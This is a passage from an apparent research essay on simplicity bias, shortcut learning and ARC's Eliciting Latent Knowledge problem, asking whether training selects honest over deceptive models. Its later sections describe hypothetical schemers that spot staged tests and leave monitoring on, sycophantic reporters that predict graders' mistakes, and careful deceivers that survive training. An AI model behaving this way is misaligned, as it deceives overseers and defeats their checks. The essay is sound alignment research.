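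In their main experiments, each example had two hidden features and 100 input numbers. The core feature alone gave the right label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable. The researchers varied availability by multiplying one feature's contribution to the input, in some tests making the shortcut 64 times as large as the core feature. They then compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would, since some reliance on an imperfect but useful feature may be correct.

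When both features were equally reliable, networks preferred the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in networks without nonlinear units. In a theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer, the bias was also absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. But the analysis doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice, because it relies on several approximations and the bias first appears in a ninth derivative.

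Multiplying a feature by 64 doesn't complicate its boundary or add an input direction, and it hardly changes the length of a program that reads the feature. It does allow smaller weights and a gentler slope, so measures based on those would count the larger feature as simpler. A test with pictures gave a similar result. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. The color of a circle is hardly simpler to read than the color of a square, yet ResNet-18, an image network, relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its color was the less reliable clue.

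The researchers also tested networks on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. The networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. When the researchers removed patches of the background, removed its color or enlarged the bird, the networks got better at classifying birds on the "wrong" background. Some of what people call simplicity bias therefore seems to be a preference for whatever is prominent. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally reliable features typically used the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. If that holds for pretrained models too, their existing representations would largely determine which shortcuts they take.

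### How the architecture sets the preference

Representations depend on the architecture as well as on earlier training. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied the effect of architecture by giving networks random weights and examining the functions they computed, without any training. They measured complexity by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and by how well a compression program could shorten a list of its outputs. Their frequency measure is

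C = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. If a function has equal strength at frequencies 1 and 3 and none elsewhere, C is 2.

Random networks with ReLU units nearly always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With sine or tanh units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, and residual connections, which let values skip a layer, pushed networks toward simple functions. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers do, pushed them toward complex ones. The researchers also built a network with no preference for any frequency. Its random functions looked like static, and it was practically useless for learning.

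The three complexity measures agreed closely across these networks. This supports the common view that all such measures track roughly the same thing, which Carlsmith calls simplicity realism and does not assume. But the comparison covered functions that random networks typically compute, and measures can agree on those while disagreeing sharply on unusual functions such as parity. An argument about goals depends on how the measures rank a few particular candidates.

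Architecture also affected which feature a trained network used. Teney and colleagues put a band of color next to handwritten digits and made both predict the training label. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the color. As the researchers shifted the preference toward complexity, the networks first got better at using the digit and then got worse. In another experiment, the correct answer depended on the remainder of a sum. A short program can compute this rule, but its output changes abruptly many times. Of three versions of the task, ReLU networks solved only the one with the fewest changes. They could fit the training data for the other two but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three.

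*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, also led by Teney, goes further by learning the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. On standard image tasks, the learned functions were close to ones already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved. On addition with remainders, the learned functions made training about ten times faster. A single function learned for 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU.

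These results complicate Hubinger's use of grokking, or delayed generalization, as evidence that training eventually reaches the simplest solution. The learned activation functions essentially removed the delay, which suggests that the delay came from a mismatch between the architecture and the task. The algorithm can be written as a short program, but a ReLU network reaches it slowly because it is not simple in the sense that the architecture favors. Grokking is still some evidence that long training can lead to short programs, though perhaps only on small tasks of this kind.

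The same method could change which half of a joined image a network relied on. With ReLU units, the network relied on the digits alone, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. With an activation function learned for the photographs, the network relied more on the photographs, but after long enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. The architecture can apparently delay the shortcut in this setting without removing it.

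### What carries over to deceptive goals

Boundary pieces, frequency and input directions all describe how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, so two goals that lead to the same behavior score the same. An honest model and a perfectly deceptive one are therefore equally simple on the training inputs. On other inputs, the abrupt change in behavior that Belrose and Pope point to makes the deceptive model less simple, if anything. By these measures, the preference for simplicity that shortcut experiments reveal doesn't favor deception and may slightly favor honesty.

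The parameter-function bound has a similar limitation. It uses the complexity of the function a network computes, so two models that give the same output for every possible input have the same upper bound, even if their motives differ. Hubinger's argument depends on the complexity of the particular algorithm inside the network, which the experiments behind the bound did not measure.

Program length does apply to goals, and his argument remains coherent if simplicity means program length. But the shortcut experiments give it little support, since their results fit a preference for prominent features or gentle slopes at least as well as a preference for short programs. Someone who relies on program length needs a separate reason to think that ordinary training minimizes it, and in the case of parity it clearly doesn't.

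Availability fits the shortcut evidence best. A goal is simple in this sense if a pretrained model could easily adopt it using a concept the model already has. That seems to favor the intended goal and close proxies for it, which were prominent in training, over a goal like maximizing hydrogen. The shortcut evidence therefore supports the worry that a model will learn a convenient proxy more than the worry that it will become a schemer, although a proxy could still develop into a schemer's goal in the way Cotra describes.

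No one appears to have measured the simplicity of an honest goal and a deceptive goal on the same scale. Carlsmith offers only rough estimates, such as the limit of 50 bits. He expects the details of such an argument to get tricky and says he would like others to work on them.

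## Whether training data can rule out the shortcut

Training can still produce a more complex solution if the simpler one gets training examples wrong. This happened in CoinRun when researchers moved the coin in a few levels, so that going right no longer worked in them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many such examples are needed and tests it on small networks.

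### The price of a more complex rule

The formula comes from data compression. Suppose one person wants to send another the labels of some images that both already have, using as few bits as possible. It may be cheapest to send a model first, and then only the information that the model fails to supply. The total cost of using a model p is

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the model's description length in bits, and p(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y for the image x. The sum runs over all the training examples. A label to which the model gives a probability of 1 costs nothing, a label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 1/8 costs three.

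If the labels are partly random, even the true probabilities leave something to send. This part of the cost is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains, on average over data sets of N examples, is

total cost = description length + N × excess data cost,

where the excess data cost is the number of extra bits per example that come from using this model instead of the true label probabilities. The description length is a one-time charge, while the second term grows with every example. An ideal learner picks the model with the smallest total. It therefore starts with a cheap, rough model and moves to a more accurate one when the savings cover the longer description.

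Suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but predicts every label perfectly. There are two possible labels, and the shortcut picks the right one 90 percent of the time. It does best by giving its answer a probability of 90 percent. Encoding a label then takes 0.15 bits when the shortcut is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.469 bits per example. After 1,000 examples, the shortcut needs 469 extra bits, well under 2,000, so the learner keeps it. The intended rule gives a shorter total description only after 2,000 / 0.469 examples, or about 4,300.

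| Shortcut is right | Excess data cost per example | Examples needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 bits | about 4,300 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | about 24,800 |
| 99.9% | 0.0114 bits | about 175,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

A more reliable shortcut lasts through more training examples, but it takes fewer counterexamples to rule out. By the switching point, the 90 percent shortcut has made about 430 mistakes, the 99 percent shortcut about 250 and the 99.9 percent shortcut about 175. The number falls because a mistake takes more bits to encode when the model was more confident. Designers who can produce a few hundred counterexamples on purpose therefore don't need to collect 175,000 ordinary examples.

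### Colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula with a network that had to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. Each image could contain three clues. The first, and the intended one, was the digit's shape. The second was its color, red or green, but the color that went with each answer depended on which of two groups the image came from. The third was a watermark in the last column of pixels, a random pattern from that group's list.

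In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one group, and there was no watermark. Shape always gave the right answer, while color alone gave it 75 percent of the time. The formula predicts that a network will use color when it has few examples and shape when it has many.

In the second scenario, the two groups were the same size, so color alone did not predict the label. The researchers also made 15 percent of the labels wrong, which limited shape to 85 percent accuracy. A network that memorized all 100 watermarks, 50 for each group, could identify an image's group and then use color to predict the recorded label, even when that label was wrong. For this scenario, the formula predicts that networks will use shape at intermediate dataset sizes, but watermarks and color once there is enough data.

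The researchers needed a description length for each rule to predict the switching points, and they estimated it from how quickly a network learned the rule. They trained networks on growing samples in which only one clue was informative. At each sample size, they measured how many more bits it took to encode the next examples with that network than with a fully trained one, then added up these extra bits to get the estimate. A rule therefore has a short estimated description length if a network can learn it from a few examples.

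They then trained new networks on all the clues together and scrambled one clue at a time to see which mattered most. The networks switched from color to shape in the first scenario and from shape to the watermark in the second, both close to the predicted sizes. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. Networks stopped using color sooner when it was less reliable, and they kept using shape for longer when the watermark lists were longer.

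This is a real test of how features compete, since the predictions came from networks that had learned each clue separately. But the description lengths were based on how quickly the networks learned, so the result is not evidence that training favors short programs. By this measure, the parity of 25 chosen bits would have an extremely long description, even though a short program computes it.

Marty and colleagues also point out some limits. Their candidate rules each use separate features, so the ideal learner switches abruptly between them, but the real networks shifted gradually and used both clues for a while. In most real tasks, many features are partly predictive and interact with each other. They used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and simple images because estimating a description length requires training a network from scratch at every sample size.

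The second scenario suggests that more data may not produce honesty, because more data favor whatever rule best predicts the recorded labels, which need not be the intended one. Systematic errors in human labels could have the same effect as the watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that some data sets can be large enough to rule out the simple shortcut but too small for the complex shortcut's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity, and that limiting the data can sometimes protect the intended rule.

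They also suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to specify complex rules, because a pretrained model already contains much of the structure those rules need. If a language model has learned what honesty is, a rule that uses the concept might need far fewer than 2,000 extra bits, and far fewer examples would be enough to rule out the shortcut. But pretraining would also reduce the bits needed for any other rule built from familiar concepts, including deceptive rules.

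### When both solutions fit perfectly

The last row of the table applies directly to deception, which Marty and colleagues do not discuss. If a deceptive policy gives the same answers as the intended one on every training example, the two have the same excess data cost. Increasing N adds the same amount to both totals, so only the description lengths can make the totals differ. More data of the same kind therefore cannot rule out the deceptive policy.

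If the honest model has the shorter description, the ideal learner prefers it from the first example onward, and extra data don't change that. The result depends entirely on whether honest or deceptive goals have the shorter description, which nobody has measured.

An exact match is an extreme case, and small differences could matter a great deal to an ideal learner. Suppose an honest goal takes 50 more bits to specify than a deceptive one, which is Carlsmith's rough upper limit, and the deceptive model gets one in a million graded yes-or-no questions wrong. Encoding the correct answers with the deceptive model then takes about 0.00002 extra bits per example, so the honest model has the shorter total description after about 2.3 million examples. If the honest goal takes only 7 more bits to specify, about 330,000 examples are enough.

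This calculation is unreliable because graders may miss the wrong answer, and because a deceptive model that never slips would also fit the data. If the extra care takes only a few more bits to specify, the data that rule out the careless deceiver will leave the careful one in place. Training that punishes slips might then produce a more careful deceiver instead of an honest model.

### Networks that kept the worse feature

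Real networks may also fail to switch when the formula seems to require it. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained kept using a linear feature that could be at most 95 percent accurate, although they had enough data to learn seven-slab features that were always right.

The linear feature is uninformative in 10 percent of examples, and a model that uses it needs one extra bit to encode the label of each. This averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 training examples. Written as a computer program, the slab rule needs six cut points instead of one, which adds only 40 bits if each takes 8 bits to write down. A learner that minimized program length, including the bits for the labels, would have switched to the slab rule after about 400 examples.

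Measuring the slab rule's complexity by learning speed could give a very different number. If a network trained only on slab features does no better than guessing until it has seen 10,000 examples, the rule's complexity would be about 10,000 bits, and a network given both features should rely on the linear one until there are about 100,000 examples. The result is therefore compatible with the formula if the slab rule's complexity is more than 4,000 bits by this measure, which is possible even though 40,000 examples are enough to learn the rule. Repeating the experiment with several hundred thousand examples would be a good test.

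The order in which the networks learned things might also explain the result. The formula describes a learner that compares finished models, while SGD changes one network step by step. Once the networks had memorized many of the examples that the linear feature couldn't classify, little gradient would have remained for learning the slabs. If so, such exceptions help only if there are too many to memorize or if the network learns from them before it memorizes them.

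Slab features may also be unusually hard to learn when an easier feature is present, since they give almost no signal at the start of training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found less difficulty with images. They joined a simple digit to a more complex picture that always agreed with the label, and varied how often the digit agreed. When the digit always agreed, the network's accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images was 0 percent. When it agreed 99 or 95 percent of the time, the network learned the complex picture well. A small share of exceptions can therefore be enough, but the switching points in the table are probably a best case for real networks.

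### Giving the exceptions more weight

If exceptions exist but are rare, designers can make them count for more in training. Researchers usually divide the data into groups by label and spurious feature. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In its training set, 4,555 images show a bird on the matching background and 240 show a mismatch. A network can do well on average and still fail on the mismatched birds, so researchers report accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

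One method, Group DRO, gives more weight to whichever group the network is currently doing worst on. A cruder method discards images until the groups are the same size. Both require a group label for each training image. A third method, Just Train Twice, trains one network normally, uses its mistakes to find the likely exceptions, and gives these more weight when training a second network.

Reweighting increases the number of extra bits per example that the formula assigns to the shortcut. A shortcut that is right 99 percent of the time needs 0.081 extra bits per example. If the exceptions are weighted to count as much as all the other examples combined, the shortcut is right only half the time by weight and needs a full extra bit. In the example with a 2,000-bit difference, this lowers the switching point from 24,800 examples to 2,000. However, putting heavy weights on a few images can't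 provide as much information as adding new images would.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared these methods with their own, last-layer retraining, on two image tasks and two language tasks. CelebA is the hair-color task that Pezeshki and colleagues used, with gender as the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "no" and "never" are the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious features. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

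| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Groups of equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The gains are large, especially on CelebA, but they depend on having exceptions with correct labels. Even Just Train Twice, which doesn't need to know the groups in its training data, uses group information to choose its settings. When researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, its score on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent. If the training data contain no exceptions, these methods have nothing to give more weight to.

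### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its matching background. It scored 38.4 percent on the group of normal test images where it did worst. When they replaced the background with plain gray, it scored 94 percent, about the same as a network trained on balanced data. The network had the information it needed to recognize the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when classifying them.

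To correct for the shortcut, designers train the network as usual and then replace its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. They train the new layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't work, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The new layer is a simple linear classifier, so training it takes very little computing time.

In the joined-image experiments, which used no pretraining, a new last layer could accurately use the second picture when it was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing. This worked even though the simple digit joined to it had predicted the label perfectly and the original network had ignored the second picture. With photographs of cars and trucks, the new layer did well only if the original training data had contained some exceptions to the shortcut, apparently because the photographs were too complex relative to the digit.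 So a perfect shortcut can sometimes prevent a network from learning the intended feature properly, but it often affects only which feature the network uses.

Retraining only the last layer can also be an incomplete repair. A standard network trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4 percent of images where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4 percent. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) nevertheless calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for this kind of problem and combines it with learned weights for the training examples.

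Retraining the last layer is the most encouraging of these repairs for making models honest. The stock-trading system must already represent whether a merger is likely, so making its answers depend on that representation might require only a small change. But the small retraining set has to include questions on which honest and dishonest answers differ, along with the correct answers. Otherwise, retraining does no more than the original training did to make the last layer use that representation.

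### Training several different models

If several solutions fit the training data, designers can try to find more than one and choose later. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a set of classifiers together and penalize them for being too similar. They compare the classifiers' input gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase a classifier's score for its answer. Classifiers that respond to the same features have similar gradients, so the penalty pushes them toward different features.

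Teney and colleagues tested this on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph. In training, any one block was enough to predict the label. With ordinary training and several common forms of regularization, all the networks used the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only another block was informative. They report that the penalty let classifiers learn patterns that the usual preference for simplicity would have led them to ignore.

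Someone still has to pick the right classifier. More images from the same source can't help, because every classifier in the set already does well on them. Teney and colleagues suggest choosing with a small test set from different conditions, with altered examples, or by having an expert inspect what each classifier uses. Their method therefore still needs outside information, but only after training.

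*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method, DivDis, that requires less of this information. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, or heads, which must all fit the labeled training data. The designers also supply unlabeled data from the new conditions, and training makes the heads' answers on these data as close to statistically independent as possible. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would be using the same feature.

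Suppose the training data show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head might learn to recognize the animal and another the background. The designers then look for images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and label a few of them to find the better head.

On a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds in the labeled data, DivDis scored 82.4 percent on the worst group, while three other ways of training a pair of classifiers scored between 33.4 and 36.0 percent. On the joined digits and photographs, it scored over 75 percent, while ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. A single label was enough to choose between the two heads. On the ordinary version of CelebA, DivDis scored only 55.0 percent on the worst group.

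These results depend heavily on the unlabeled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the digit and photograph matched in those data in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. DivDis worked best when the two were unrelated. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards outright disagreement, worked best when the usual pairing was always reversed. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the usual pairing held throughout the unlabeled data, both methods should perform at chance, because a head that used the digit and a head that used the photograph would make the same predictions.

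Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always choose the best head, so these failures came from the search for different solutions rather than the choice among them. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two heads made no meaningful difference. Searching for different solutions therefore doesn't guarantee finding the intended one.

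### Removing the features that come first

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to suppress simple features during training. They assume that such features appear in a network's early layers and crowd out complex ones. They attach a small extra network to one of the middle layers and train it to predict the label from that layer's features. They then adjust the layers below until the extra network's predictions are no better than chance, which erases the features it was using. Repeating these two steps forces the later layers to use other features.

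They report relative improvements of 3.2 percent on a test of recognizing activities such as climbing against unusual backgrounds, 4 percent on a set of ImageNet photographs, and about 11 percent on photographs chosen because ImageNet models got them wrong. In all three tests, the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. Of these repairs, then, only the sieve might work without examples on which the two solutions disagree. In one version of the activity test, however, the researchers used such examples to choose the settings.

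The sieve replaces this information with the assumption that the feature a network finds early is the wrong one. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature is sometimes the best one, so they use performance on held-out data to decide how much to suppress. If honest answering is the simple solution, as in the hopeful case, a sieve could remove it. And if an honest and a deceptive model use the same knowledge and differ only in their goals, erasing simple features would damage both without distinguishing between them.

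### Whether dishonest models leave any exceptions

All of these repairs except the sieve need inputs on which the intended solution and the shortcut disagree, and someone who can tell which is right. Waterbirds meets both conditions easily, because anyone can paste a duck onto a forest background and label it correctly. Dishonest models are harder to deal with, for reasons that depend on the kind of dishonesty.

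Inputs that distinguish a sycophant from an honest model are easy to find, because their answers differ whenever the graders hold a false belief, and people hold many. But on these questions the graders will label the sycophant's answer as correct. Reweighting such examples, or retraining the last layer on them, would therefore strengthen the sycophancy that the designers wanted to remove.

Designers could instead use questions whose answers become known later, or that experts can settle at great expense. Such questions are scarce, so it helps that DivDis needs few labels. Unlabeled hard questions are abundant, so designers could train several heads to disagree about them, then settle a few cases to choose among the heads. It is uncertain whether any of the heads would be honest, because they could disagree in many ways, and Benoit and colleagues got no real benefit from training more heads.

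Designers can easily label the behavior they want from a schemer, but they lack inputs on which it would act differently from an honest model. Everyone agrees that a model should not disable its monitoring, but if designers stage an opportunity to do so and the schemer recognizes the test, it will leave the monitoring on, as an honest model would. Giving such examples more weight does not help, and diverse training has the same problem that Benoit and colleagues describe for unlabeled data in which the shortcut always holds.

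Staged opportunities could still help with a model that can't yet tell they are staged, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Designers might therefore be able to train away a bad goal early, before the model understands its situation well enough to hide it. They would have to guess in advance which situations would reveal the goal, and later training could still introduce a new one.

Inspecting how a model reaches its answers might avoid both problems. In one test, Lee and colleagues chose between two heads without any new labels. Both heads gave the same answer to an ordinary training image, but a map of the pixels that influenced each answer showed that one head was using the digit and the other the photograph. Like the scrambling test, the pixel map needs features that occupy separate parts of the image, and the researchers already knew which part mattered. An equivalent method for honesty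 would show whether a model's answer came from what it represents as true or from something else, even when both led to the same words, but nobody has a comparably simple way to do this.

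## Whether honest answering is simpler than predicting the evaluator

The sycophant's rule, saying whatever a human evaluator would believe, is a close rival to honest answering. A model could learn this rule even if it were far too limited to scheme. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theoretical problems in AI safety, has made the most detailed comparison of the two policies.

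### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

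Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both lead to the same video, so people rate them equally. But the predictor must have taken the picture into account, or it would not have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond. The predictor therefore contains information about the tampering that doesn't appear in the video. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. More cameras might help for a while, but the system would keep searching for plans that fool the new cameras too.

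The simplest proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in plain language. Designers train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer, for example because a weak AI chose the actions and any tampering was obvious. They then ask it about scenes that people can't follow.

An honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, would translate the predictor's representation of the vault into human concepts. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space. The reporter would find the point that contains the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault or inside the thief's bag. An evaluator-predicting reporter, which ARC calls the human simulator, would use only the videos and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them, and would give that conclusion as its answer.

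The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* expresses the person's reasoning as a formula. Let s be a possible course of events, O(s) the observation it would produce, and ω what the person actually observes. Let Answer(q, p) be the answer to question q for someone whose beliefs are the probabilities p. An idealized person then gives the answer

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

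The person considers only the scenarios that fit the video and weighs them by how likely they seemed beforehand. If a safe diamond seemed a thousand times as likely as an undetectable fake, someone who sees a diamond on the screen will be 99.9 percent sure it is there. The evaluator-predicting reporter computes this formula. The honest reporter can use the same Answer function, but it takes the probabilities p from the predictor, and those may make it nearly certain that the diamond is gone.

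When people understand a scene, the two sets of probabilities lead to the same answers, so both reporters get the same training score. If a theft leaves no trace on the video, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the evaluator-predicting reporter answers that it is safe. A system that chose its actions using the second answer would again favor plans that fool the camera.

### Advantages of predicting the evaluator

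Training may favor a reporter that predicts the evaluator's answers over an honest one, because people make mistakes, some of them predictable. The predicting reporter will reproduce the predictable mistakes, so it will fit the training labels better. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside for most of their report and assume perfect labels, because they think training could favor the predicting reporter even then.

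A model may also be able to predict the evaluator by reusing what it has learned about people. A system that trades stocks has to anticipate what investors will believe, and a language model has to anticipate what people will write. Such a model already has the machinery to work out what a person would say, so a reporter that predicts the evaluator only needs to point to it. Suppose this pointer takes 1,000 bits, while an honest reporter needs 10,000 bits to translate the model's concepts into ordinary language. Both reporters rely on the same knowledge of the world, so its size doesn't affect the comparison, and the evaluator-predicting reporter is simpler by 9,000 bits.

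The translation could take many bits because the model's concepts might differ from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles about society, without referring to the beliefs or preferences of individuals. It should still be good at predicting what a particular person will say, but an honest answer about what that person wants would require a concept that its forecasts never used. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference between higher-level and lower-level concepts. They say that language models might think mostly in human concepts, but that some of the models' thinking might also be quite alien and have no short explanation.

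Training on human text makes both reporters simpler. It probably gives a model many human concepts, which shortens the honest reporter's translation. It also teaches the model a great deal about what people say, which helps the reporter that predicts the evaluator. But a language model has learned to imitate millions of writers, so that reporter would also have to specify which of them is the evaluator. It is hard to tell without experiments which reporter benefits more.

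### How label errors add up

Marty and colleagues use a formula that adds a model's description length to the extra bits it needs for each label, with a lower total being better. Suppose graders answer 1 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly for a predictable reason, such as a camera angle that always misleads them. The evaluator-predicting reporter matches every label, including the wrong ones. The honest reporter disagrees with 1 percent of the labels, so it needs 0.081 extra bits per example. Even if the honest reporter's description were 10,000 bits shorter, it would lose its advantage after about 124,000 examples.

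| Labels with a predictable error | Extra bits per example for the honest reporter | Examples before the evaluator-predicting reporter wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | about 35,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | about 877,000 |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough |

These grading errors count against the honest reporter, the intended solution, whereas exceptions to an ordinary shortcut count against the shortcut. If the honest reporter also has the longer description, it does worse than a predictor of the evaluator at every sample size, and more data of this kind widens the gap.

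Random errors, such as a grader pressing the wrong button, don't have this effect because neither reporter can predict them.

Designers could ask experts to recheck some of the labels. Every corrected label would count against a reporter that predicts the original graders, but a reporter could predict the experts instead, and experts make predictable mistakes too. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection in *ELK prize results*, its report on a contest for solutions to the problem. Several entrants proposed training a reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead extrapolate to a judge slightly more careful than the last one, who would still miss some tampering.

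More careful judgments could still help by making the evaluator harder to predict, especially if experts work with other AI systems. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that predicting such a process might be too slow or complex, or that the process might answer every question correctly, but says that relying on either possibility would require a new argument.

### Penalizing complexity

With perfect labels, designers could still try to favor the honest reporter by adding a complexity penalty to the training score. This might work because the evaluator-predicting reporter has to specify an entire model of human reasoning, including how concepts relate to one another, while the honest reporter only has to specify how each concept appears in the predictor. Designers could increase this difference by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in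 the vault. An honest reporter would then need to translate only a few concepts, while predicting a person's answer might still require a full model of human reasoning.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they look for counterexamples. Their counterexample here is a very large predictor, which might represent a room as physical fields. To report how many people are in the room, an honest reporter would have to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into solid objects, and solid objects into people. Each additional layer can lengthen the translation, but the human model stays the same size. If the human model takes a million bits and each layer of translation takes 50,000, the honest reporter is more complex when there are more than 20 layers.

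They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that it has a limit, since the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think translation could already be quite complicated for existing neural networks, whose inner workings look complex. The example refutes the claim that a complexity penalty always selects honesty, but it provides little evidence about which reporter is simpler in an ordinary network.

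The example also assumes that the reporter predicting the evaluator needs its own model of human reasoning. If it can use one already inside the predictor, as in the 1,000-bit case above, the complexity penalty could favor it over the honest reporter even when the honest reporter's translation is fairly short. The penalty therefore seems least reliable for language models and other systems that already predict people well.

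### Penalizing computation time

A penalty on computation time gives the honest reporter a better chance, because the predictor has already computed what happened in the vault and the honest reporter can look up the result. The evaluator-predicting reporter has to compute what a person would infer from the video, even to answer one simple question. A larger predictor does more inference that the honest reporter can reuse, so this advantage might last as systems grow. The penalty would apply only to the reporter, not the predictor, which partly avoids Hubinger's objection that a strong preference for fast models produces poor ones.

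The advantage disappears if the training scenes are too easy. The evaluator-predicting reporter can then find the human answer with a small, fixed amount of computation, while the honest one may have to search a predictor with 10^13 variables. Designers would need scenes that people can label correctly even though the answer is hard to infer from the video. A scene that depends on breaking a code wouldn't work, because both reporters might fail. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever data set would give the honest reporter a large enough advantage, and they find this approach more hopeful than their earlier attempts.

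Designers could also penalize the reporter for using late parts of the predictor's computation. This would favor honest answers when the predictor computes what happened to the diamond earlier than what people will believe about it. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen that rips some time later. The predictor can compute that the diamond is gone as soon as it has simulated the theft, but it must also simulate the rip to predict what people will believe. The order reverses if the thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor then computes that people will think the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it, so a penalized reporter could answer "safe" based on the earlier result.

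Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, because a translation fits only one predictor, while a method for predicting people works with any predictor that outputs a video. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. The check would add little complexity if the predictor had a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

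Comparing answers across scenes may be more useful. If a reporter mentions tampering when it is visible but never in nearly identical scenes where people would miss it, that suggests the reporter is predicting what people would believe. To avoid being caught this way, it would have to keep its answers consistent across many scenes, and telling the truth might take less computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists and could be fast enough to beat honest answering, but they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

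### What the counterexamples assume

Christiano and colleagues write that they first thought the main difficulty was finding any loss function that favors the honest reporter. By the end of the report, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of this problem. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental obstacle rather than many technical problems with particular methods. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

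The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes. Many of its counterexamples assume that predicting a person is much simpler and faster than translating. For example, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is happening in the vault, since an honest reporter gives different answers about a theft and a safe diamond even if the videos match. But an evaluator-predicting reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible. Its answers would also vary, without becoming more honest. If predicting people is simple and fast, so is this version. Someone who thinks translation is simpler and faster than predicting people for real models can accept all these counterexamples and remain hopeful.

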